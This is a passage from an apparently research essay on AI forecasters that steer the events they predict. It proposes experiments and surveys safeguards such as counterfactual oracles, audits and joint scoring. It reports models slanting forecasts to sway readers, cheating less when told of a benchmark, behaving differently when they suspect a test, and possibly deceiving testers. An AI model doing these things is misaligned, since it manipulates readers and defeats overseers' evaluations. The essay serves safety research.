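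If an experiment found no steering, testers would want to know whether it could have detected any. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, dealt with this problem in a similar design. They first had seven models choose between many pairs of outcomes to learn which each model preferred. They then gave the models writing tasks in matched pairs of prompts. Both prompts promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition, but one named an outcome the model ranked high and the other named one it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the texts without seeing the promises.

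Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. But texts written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% against those from the ordinary prompt, and texts from a prompt that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2%. The judges could therefore detect better writing, so the 51.2% result is evidence that preferred outcomes had little or no effect on writing quality.

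Zhou and Ackerman's result gives some reason to expect that models won't steer toward outcomes they say they prefer. But their models could help the preferred outcome only by writing better, whereas a forecaster can help it by changing a number. The models also responded to one kind of consequence. When winning would fund something generally harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts written for no stated cause.

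An equivalent check for the forecasting experiment is to tell the model outright to write a forecast that will fill the theatre. If the measures barely change under this instruction, they are too weak to detect subtler steering. Testers could also give the instruction while the model imitates each author, which would show whether a scored forecaster resists a request that a pundit follows.

### How many answers?

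Suppose 20% of answers steer under one prompt and 10% under another. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for a false alarm, the number of answers needed for each prompt is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196,

or about 200. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Subtracting the baselines in the table above adds noise from two more groups, and the requirement rises to about 270 answers in each of the four groups.

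Detecting smaller effects takes many more answers. Testers would need about 2,300 answers per prompt to detect a fall in the steering rate from 2% to 1%. Such small effects matter if steering is rare but happens on the few questions where it does the most harm.

The answers also have to be independent, which 200 answers to one question about one theatre would not be. A model that steers once on a question will probably steer on it again. If testers take m answers to each question, and answers to the same question have a correlation of r, they need about 1 + (m − 1)r times as many answers. With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.3, the 200 answers become 740, spread over 74 questions. Using the same questions under every prompt helps, because hard and easy questions then affect all the prompts equally.

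The experiment would need 7,200 answers, 200 for each of the 36 versions, which is cheap for most models. But 36 versions allow 630 pairwise comparisons, and about 30 of those would pass a 5% threshold by chance even if the differences between versions had no effect. Testers should therefore choose the comparison between the platform entry and the pundit in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

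### Measuring the rationale

Since the model can also steer through its rationale, testers would have to measure the text as well as the number.

Calls to action are the easiest to count. They include direct advice, such as "book soon," and hints, such as a remark that cautious depositors have already moved their savings. Judges should mark them without knowing the source or the audience. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the judges also saw each pair of texts in both orders, because a judge may favor whichever text comes first.

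One-sided evidence is harder to judge, because a rationale for a 10% forecast ought to mention more reasons against the event than for it. Testers can simplify this by giving the model ten true facts about the theatre, five that favor a sell-out and five that don't, and asking it to mention four. If it chooses two of each when nobody will read the forecast, but three or four favorable facts when the newspaper will print it, the audience has changed its selection. An honest forecaster might raise the forecast by 3 points because it will be published, but that would hardly justify dropping most of the unfavorable facts.

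Both measures describe the text but don't show whether it affects readers. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured that effect directly in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. In their study, 162 people with medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam and rated their confidence. They then read a model's analysis and could change their answers.

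Overall, reading the analyses raised readers' accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases on average, the reader changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Among readers who started with the correct answer, 5.6% abandoned it after reading an analysis that reached the same answer, compared with 10.3% after reading one that reached a wrong answer. One reader correctly judged that a patient with good hearing needed no treatment for earwax, then wavered because undiagnosed hearing loss came up in the model's analysis.

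Some of these readers might have changed their minds anyway on a second look, so a test of source prompts should randomly assign readers to different texts, with one group seeing only the number. All the texts should give the same number and draw on the same ten facts, so that any difference between the groups comes from the choice and wording of the facts.

Readers should also make a choice with real money at stake. In a simulated bank run, each reader could have a $5 bonus in a bank and decide whether to withdraw it or leave it to earn another dollar, at the risk of losing everything if too many others withdraw. If 20% withdrew after reading a platform-style rationale and 30% after reading a pundit's, detecting that difference would take about 290 readers per group. Because testers write the bank's rules, they can calculate the best choice for each reader and see whether a text moved people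 toward it or away from it.

Human readers are expensive, so testers may want to use language models instead. Cheng and colleagues did this in a further study, prompting some simulated readers to reason by the rules of probability and others to show common human biases. They describe these readers as probes for comparing texts, not as an attempt to reproduce human decisions. Simulated readers could be useful for picking out the 50 most suspicious rationales from several thousand. The estimate of how many depositors would withdraw should still come from people, because a simulated reader has no savings and may favor the same kinds of text as the model that wrote the rationale.

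Testers should also measure accuracy. Otherwise, the prompt that produces the most evasive answers would look best, because a model that answers 50% to everything and never explains itself would do very well on most of these measures despite being useless to a newspaper. Testers should calculate the model's Brier score on separate questions whose outcomes readers can't affect, such as next week's rainfall. The persona studies found little effect on accuracy, so a large loss would be surprising.

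### Imitation or the model's own tendency?

If the model steers while writing as a pundit, testers have to separate the pundit's steering from the model's own. Hubinger and colleagues see the same difficulty with their test, since a predictive model will look more goal-directed when a prompt leads it to imitate someone with goals. They recommend comparing the model with people. If it shows more goal-directed behavior than humans do, that is some evidence that it isn't merely predicting a human, though it could still be predicting an unusually purposeful author.

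For forecasts, testers would recruit real platform participants and real columnists, then tell half of each group that a newspaper will print their forecasts and the other half that nobody will see them. If publication leads real columnists to exaggerate by 10 points, and leads the model to exaggerate by 14 when writing as a columnist, the model adds about 4 points of its own.

Other researchers have run into this problem with the HI-ADS test, short for "hidden incentives for auto-induced distributional shift". The system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward in the current round but raises it in the next. A system that ignores its effect on later rounds should never cooperate, but some training methods that count only the immediate reward can produce systems that cooperate.

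The test was designed for training methods, and there are two ways to adapt it to a finished language model. Testers could explain the game in a prompt, but a model that cooperates may only be imitating a cooperative player, and the result could depend heavily on the wording. They could instead train the model on the game with rewards for the current round only. Cooperation after that training would be more worrying, because the rewards discouraged it. The model's original training data may also describe the test, in which case the model could recognise it and play accordingly.

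One suggested way to separate imitation from the model's own behavior is to look for a response that appears under a surprisingly wide range of prompts. The six sources in the proposed experiment offer such a range. If the model favors closing the street whether it writes as a pundit, a platform participant or an encyclopedia, imitation becomes a less likely explanation. The human comparison is still necessary, because most human authors may share the preference, as they might for a bank's survival. Another suggestion is to use material so unlike the training data that the model has nobody to imitate, such as a carefully constructed invented language. That would suit the HI-ADS game better than the source prompts, which work only if the model knows the author.

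*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) gives good reasons not to rely on a model's own answer about whether it would shade a forecast to protect depositors, although asking would be much easier than testing its behavior. Blandfort and Pawar measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their actual behavior (0.04).

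Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same information gave 0.28, so the models' answers reflected general knowledge about AI rather than knowledge of themselves. The models also predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's denial of steering therefore gives testers very little information, and they could learn more by comparing its forecasts.

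### Does the model suspect a test?

All these comparisons assume that the model believes the prompt's description of its audience. Recent models often doubt such descriptions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. A model that suspects a test may assume that no newspaper will print its forecast, even if the prompt says one will. It would then treat the "public" prompt like the "ignored" one, and a model that steers real readers would seem harmless.

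Models that suspect they are being tested can bias the results either way. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that they may behave well because someone is testing them, or badly because nothing they do in a simulation has consequences. Evidence on the size of this effect conflicts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching their reasoning for the word "test" isn't enough to detect suspicion.

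A model's belief about what a test is for may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Stating that the situation was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the test's right objective and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions.

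A newer model may be more sensitive to the mention of a test. peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) reports a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, on a task where models tend to cheat. With one added line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

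A platform-style prompt with a question, resolution criteria and a closing date looks a lot like an item from a forecasting benchmark, while a request from a newspaper editor looks more like ordinary use. If the model steers less on the platform page, it may be because it treats the page as a test, and the imitated forecaster may have no effect.

Testers can check whether suspicion of being tested explains the platform prompt's advantage by adding a line about a benchmark to half of the prompts. If the pundit prompt produces steering in 20% of answers without the line and 10% with it, while the platform prompt produces 10% either way, suspicion could plausibly explain the whole advantage. If the line changes nothing under either prompt, that explanation becomes much less likely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) similarly argues that developers should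 report how much such awareness changes behavior, because counting how often it occurs doesn't measure that.

A better check is to make the prompt true, so that the model is right to believe that people will read its answer. A theatre, a quiz club or a local newspaper could agree to publish the model's forecasts about harmless events, with a note telling readers that an experiment is under way. The organisation could send the requests through the same channel as its other work, without mentioning steering. Such a study would be slower and smaller.

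Even this can't rule out deception. Hubinger and colleagues warn that no test of behavior can, because a deceptive model could give whatever answers keep testers from noticing it. They also want to use such tests only on models that haven't trained on similar questions, because training could teach the right answers without changing the tendency behind them. Developers who adopted the theatre and street questions would therefore have to keep them out of their training data.

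### Which results would settle it?

If the proposal is right, scored and neutral authors will steer less than a pundit when people can act on the forecast, and brevity, caution or suspicion won't explain the difference.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The platform entry steers less than both the pundit and the brief, cautious prompt, at similar accuracy | Supports the proposal |
| The brief, cautious prompt does as well as the platform entry | Counts against it, since the source adds nothing |
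| The invented platform does as well as the real one | Supports the prompt as a practical tool, but suggests that style matters more than a real record |
| The top-ranked forecaster steers more than the anonymous participant | Supports scored authors with little influence, and counts against asking for the best |
| The model favors the same outcomes equally strongly under every source | Counts against it, and suggests a learned tendency to steer |
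| The numbers become more honest but the rationales become more one-sided | Supports it only for forecasts without text |
| The advantage disappears when every prompt mentions a benchmark | Leaves the matter open, because suspicion may explain the advantage |
| No source produces steering, although the model steers when told to | Suggests that this model doesn't need the prompt |

If a model doesn't steer under any source, reporting that it didn't steer under platform prompts would be true but could easily mislead readers into crediting the prompts. The same model would have done as well with a plain question, so testers should publish the plain-question result alongside every other result.

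The reduction would also need to be large enough to matter. If a platform entry cuts steering from 20% to 18%, a big enough experiment would detect the change, but a newspaper would still print a slanted forecast about once a week. If steering falls to 10% but the Brier score on the rainfall questions worsens by 0.02, a newspaper that prints forecasts about banks might accept the loss of accuracy, but a farmer who wants rainfall forecasts would have no reason to.

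## Which other safeguards cover what source conditioning misses?

A source prompt can get a model to imitate a more restrained author, but it doesn't change what training rewards or determine which forecast to give when either 10% or 90% would prove accurate once published. Other safeguards address these problems more directly. The strongest ones need a developer's help, and several make the forecast less accurate once people have read it.

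### Scoring only unread forecasts

A forecaster gains nothing by influencing readers if it earns points only when there are no readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, used this idea to design what they call a counterfactual oracle. At the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance of a bank run, and the model answers.
2. A random draw erases the answer one time in 20, before anyone sees it.
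3. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.
4. Otherwise the model gets a reward of zero whatever happens to the bank, and the newspaper prints the forecast.

The model has to answer before the draw, so it can't give one answer to readers and another to the scorer. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if nobody publishes a forecast. A forecast of 100% gets no reward when the newspaper prints it, and after an erasure its expected Brier score is 0.70, which is worse than the 0.21 for a forecast of 30%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to make the same argument, that events in the world where people read the answer don't affect the reward, so there is no incentive to influence them.

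Random erasure protects better than training on past events alone, because any live question might count toward the model's score. A model trained only on past events could get around that training if it can tell old questions from live ones.

The model learns slowly, however. A newspaper that asks one question a day and erases one answer in 20 gets about 18 scored forecasts a year. The automatic system must also settle each question without help, and the model must not be able to manipulate that system. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

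The design also makes published forecasts less accurate. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which ranged from 0 to 25 when the forecast was erased and nobody saw it. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after the network predicted 6. An accurate forecast, taking its own effect into account, would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero only on erased forecasts. By their formula, even a perfectly trained network's published forecasts would have a root-mean-square error of about 4.4, when the average profit without a published forecast is 12.5.

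Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such answers describe the wrong world, because anyone who asks the question will read the answer. This objection is fair if a depositor wants to know tonight's risk of a bank run, but it has less force for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. A regulator, for example, can use an estimate of how likely a bank run is if nobody acts.

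Erasing one forecast doesn't help much if somebody else supplies another. Suppose the newspaper erases the first model's answer, asks a second model and prints its forecast of 90%. The run becomes 90% likely, and the first model would have scored best by saying 90% too. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A newspaper can follow that rule but can't stop a rival from publishing another model's forecast. Hubinger and colleagues add that other models may predict what the erased answer would have been, and people may act on those predictions. If the models are similar enough, each can expect the others to give the same answer it does, and the forecast can become self-fulfilling again.

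Source prompts work well with random erasure because the prompt selects a restrained author and the scoring discourages the model from adding its own steering to that author's forecast.

### Asking about a world without readers

A user who can't change the rewards can still ask the model what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Asking for a sealed forecast, as suggested earlier in place of the instruction to minimize Brier scores, is a simple version of this. Hubinger and colleagues examined stronger versions, mainly with much more capable models in mind.

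They see a clear benefit, because a model that predicts a world where its forecast goes unseen has no reason to consider its influence there. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if the prompt says people ignored this one, the model may infer that something strange has happened, perhaps even that a deceptive AI has taken control. They think it would be better for people to commit in advance to ignoring the forecast if a random number generator produces a certain number. The prompt then says that the generator produced that number, which requires only luck.

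A prompt can show the model a number but can't prove that it was random. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 100,000 chance to someone having rigged the generator to produce this number. If an unrigged generator produces it one time in 20, seeing the number raises the chance of rigging to only about 0.02%. If an unrigged generator produces it one time in a million, the chance rises to about 91%. Hubinger and colleagues also worry that people in the predicted world would take a very lucky number as evidence that they live in a simulation, and behave differently. Both problems are smaller if erasure is fairly common.

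A newspaper could therefore delete one forecast in 20 at random, and ask the model what will happen if this forecast is deleted. The prompt would then be true, and the newspaper could check the model's accuracy on the deleted forecasts. The model might still largely ignore the rare case and answer as if the forecast will be kept.

Since other models can bring the influence back, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably has to describe a world with no powerful AI. It might mention a disaster that destroyed the chip factories, or a long slump in AI research. Such evidence can only partly lower the probability the model assigns to a powerful AI existing, because an AI that already existed might have faked the evidence.

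A plainer objection for a forecaster is that the prompt changes the question. A disaster that destroyed the world's chip factories would also hurt many of Northgate's borrowers, so depositors could learn very little about their own bank from the chance of a bank run in that imagined world. This is less of a problem for Hubinger and colleagues, who mostly wanted to extract research from such a world, because a good proof found there would be just as good here.

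### Asking about the past

No forecast can change an event that has already happened. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways to use this. The user can limit questions to the period between the end of the training data and the completion of the model. If the data stop in June and the developer finishes the model in September, the user can ask about July. Or the user can describe a past that differs from the real one and ask what followed. This allows far more questions, but the model was trained on data about what really happened and may treat the altered past as fiction or as a sign of manipulation.

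Even a real past date doesn't rule out all steering. If the model doesn't know that the date is past, it may believe its answer can still affect what happens. It also knows that somebody later built it, and might skew its predictions toward a world in which that happens. If similar models existed at the time, it might reason that they would make the same predictions, and choose one that would have come true because they made it too. These worries apply only if the model reasons about its own situation in some detail.

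The main drawback for a newspaper of asking only about past events is that readers want to know about the future. Some past events are still unknown, though. For example, Northgate may not publish the total of last week's withdrawals until January. A forecast can't change that total, so the model can't improve its score by influencing anyone. The forecast could still frighten readers into withdrawing money this week. A platform-style prompt would work with its closing date set to last week.

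### Audits and fixed rewards

Chan looked for a way to pay forecasters that stays honest when their forecasts influence events. An auditor may catch a forecaster who misreports, and the chance of this rises with the distance between the forecast and p, the event's probability before publication. For the Brier score, in the model where a published forecast moves the event's probability a fraction α of the way toward itself, the best report is

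p + α(2p − 1)/(qc + 2 − 4α),

if this lies between 0 and 1 and the penalty is large enough for the formula to hold. Here c is the penalty for failing an audit and q sets how fast the risk of failing rises. Take the event with a 70% chance and an influence of three-tenths, where the best report without audits was 85%. With q = 2, a penalty of 1 lowers it to 74.3%, and a penalty of 10 lowers it to 70.6%. Chan proves that no penalty, however large, removes the exaggeration entirely under a strictly proper score, unless p is exactly 50% or the event is certain either way.

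Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score and paying the forecaster a fixed amount, subject only to an audit. The forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable event and does best by reporting p. This makes sense for a human forecaster with a salary, but Chan doesn't know how to make an audit a deterrent for an algorithm. The audit also requires some knowledge of p, which is what the newspaper wanted from the forecaster. A developer could ask a panel of experts to estimate p and penalize the model for departing from their estimate, but the model would then learn the panel's mistakes.

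Oesterheld and colleagues show that a developer could still score accuracy but use a different formula. For yes-or-no questions, if readers' response has a known maximum slope, some scoring rules bring the best report as close as one likes to a fixed point. But the penalties become extremely uneven. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. Such a rule would still give higher scores at one end of the range, so it could favor the bank's 90% over its 10%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best report as close to a fixed point.

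### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules are for forecasters who advise someone choosing between actions. In one of Hudson's examples, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and most of them die.

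Even if the unit asks for the risks with and without extra care before deciding, a single forecaster could still improve its expected score by giving a false forecast. The outcome is easier to predict at a 90% risk without extra care than at a 20% risk with it (the expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, and lower is better). If the forecaster reports that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the doctors withhold the care and never find out that the 95% was wrong.

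Under joint scoring, at least two forecasters answer, and each is rewarded by how much better it scores than the average of the others. The doctors take the most favorable forecast for each treatment and choose the treatment that looks best. Suppose one forecaster falsely gives a 95% chance of a good outcome with extra care, and the other honestly gives 20%. The patient gets the extra care, and the dishonest forecaster's Brier score is worse than the other's by 0.75², or about 0.56, on average. If both are honest, they tie under either treatment, so neither gains when the patient's outcome is more predictable.

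Hudson's main result is that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities, and all the forecasters are honest about that action. They have no reason to lie about the rejected actions, but they have a strict reason to be honest about them only if the decision-maker sometimes picks at random among the actions she finds acceptable. Hudson also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this competitive kind can give the guarantee.

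The theorem makes the strong assumption that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. The decision-maker must have consistent preferences and always believe the most favorable forecast, even when the forecasters disagree. Her list of actions must also be detailed enough. For example, if a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the forecaster can still influence what she orders.

Hudson tested the method in the artificial world described earlier, where models trained without competition had learned to steer. Models trained to compete became more accurate about both the chosen actions and all eight possible actions, and the decision-maker's satisfaction kept rising. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as competing against a slightly different forecast from the same network. But when Hudson tried to remove steering that a model had already learned, competition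 worked better than returning to historical data only if the two forecasts differed.

Joint scoring suits a regulator who has to decide whether to guarantee Northgate's deposits. A newspaper would find it hard to use, because thousands of depositors make their own decisions. The competing models could each use a source prompt, but a developer has to train them against each other. A user who only asks one model for both conditional forecasts is asking the more useful question, but doesn't get the protection against lying.

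### Training toward stable forecasts

A model can also learn to allow for its influence without earning anything from it. The developer publishes the model's forecasts, records how often the events happen, and retrains the model to predict that frequency as though it were fixed. Under a strictly proper score, the best new forecast for a group of similar events is the observed frequency, so

next forecast = f(current forecast).

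The process settles only at a fixed point, which researchers call a performatively stable forecast. The model is not rewarded for making a run more predictable, because each update treats the depositors' behavior as given. If the newspaper prints a forecast of 100%, runs happen 94.6% of the time, so the next round lowers the forecast to 94.6%. Repeated rounds bring it to 90%.

Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the starting forecast and other accidents of training determine which fixed point the model reaches. In the bank example, forecasts that start below 60% move to 10%, and those that start above 60% move to 90%. The procedure never compares these two outcomes, so depositors can suffer a bank run that nobody chose.

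A source prompt could affect this. In the earlier invented example, the scored forecaster said 10%, well below the line, while the anonymous commenter said 60%, exactly on it. But a developer who picked the prompt for this reason would be choosing the outcome. Bengio and colleagues want people to make such choices openly, in separate code with written criteria that others can audit. One such criterion could be to prefer the fixed point with the lower predicted harm. They would also keep the results of published forecasts from influencing the current training run, so their model would not learn through repeated retraining.

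Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among fixed points, and proposes that it report a range instead. A user can estimate this range by asking for the chance of a run with no forecast, then the chance if the newspaper printed that number, and so on until the answers settle at a fixed point. Under fairly mild conditions, the range runs from the first answer to that fixed point. For the bank, that is 10% to 30%. A version that treats all the fixed points equally would report 10% to 90%, which would be of little use to a depositor. The system must predict well how readers would react to forecasts that nobody has published, and Heitzig leaves open how it would learn to do this.

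Retraining may also fail to settle. Near a fixed point, each round multiplies a small error by the slope of the response function, so the error shrinks only if the slope is between −1 and 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a similar condition for models in general. It warns that forcing the process to settle by adding a stronger penalty to the training objective may eliminate the meaningful fixed points.

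The intensive care unit has no fixed point. If the model forecasts that 90% of the patients will die, the unit gives them extra care and only 20% die. A model retrained on that result forecasts 20%, so the unit withholds the extra care and 90% die. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a random mixture of models can be stable where no single model is. Here, the mixture could forecast just under 70% for five patients in seven, who would get no extra care, and just over 70% for the other two, who would. About 70% of the patients would then die, as forecast, compared with 20% if they all got extra care. A stable forecast can therefore be accurate on average and still do great harm.

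*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably adjusted retraining can converge even when the forecasts have a strong influence, if the data contain even a small signal that the forecasts don't affect. The developer also needs to see the outcomes. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo found that retraining on only the outcomes that happen to be observed can keep the model from reaching the true stable point. They propose planning for the worst case within a plausible range for the missing outcomes, which keeps the model within a bounded distance of that point.

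### Who can apply them?

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Main cost | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring only unread forecasts | Rewards for influencing readers | Slow learning, and errors after publication | Developer |
| Asking for the unread case | Attention to readers | The model may not believe it, and errors after publication | Any user |
| Describing a world without powerful AI | Influence through other models | Changes the question | Any user |
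| Asking only about the past | Influence on the event in question | Few useful questions | Any user |
| Fixed reward with audits | Rewards for predictable events | Needs a trusted estimate of the answer | Developer |
| Joint scoring | Steering a decision | Needs competing forecasters and one decision-maker | Developer |
| Retraining toward stability | Rewards for exaggeration | Arbitrary fixed point, or none | Developer |
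| Reporting a range | Choice among fixed points | Less precise, and needs estimates of readers' reactions | Any user, with repeated prompts |

A model with a learned tendency to steer can ignore the methods open to any user, just as it can ignore the source prompt. These methods take almost no effort to combine, however, as long as the prompt doesn't contradict itself. A public platform entry that nobody will read makes little sense, so the prompt could instead describe an entry on a platform that seals its forecasts. Similarly, a world without powerful AI is hard to reconcile with a 2026 tournament full of bots. For Northgate, a newspaper could ask for a sealed platform entry that states an honest belief, and print only the number. If it can choose its topics, it could prefer questions that its readers can't affect.

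A newspaper that buys its forecasts from an AI company can't change how the model is trained, but it can ask whether the company uses the outcomes of published forecasts to reward the model or to choose between versions of it. If so, the company could instead score only forecasts that it withheld at random, and the newspaper would have to accept an occasional day with no forecast to print.
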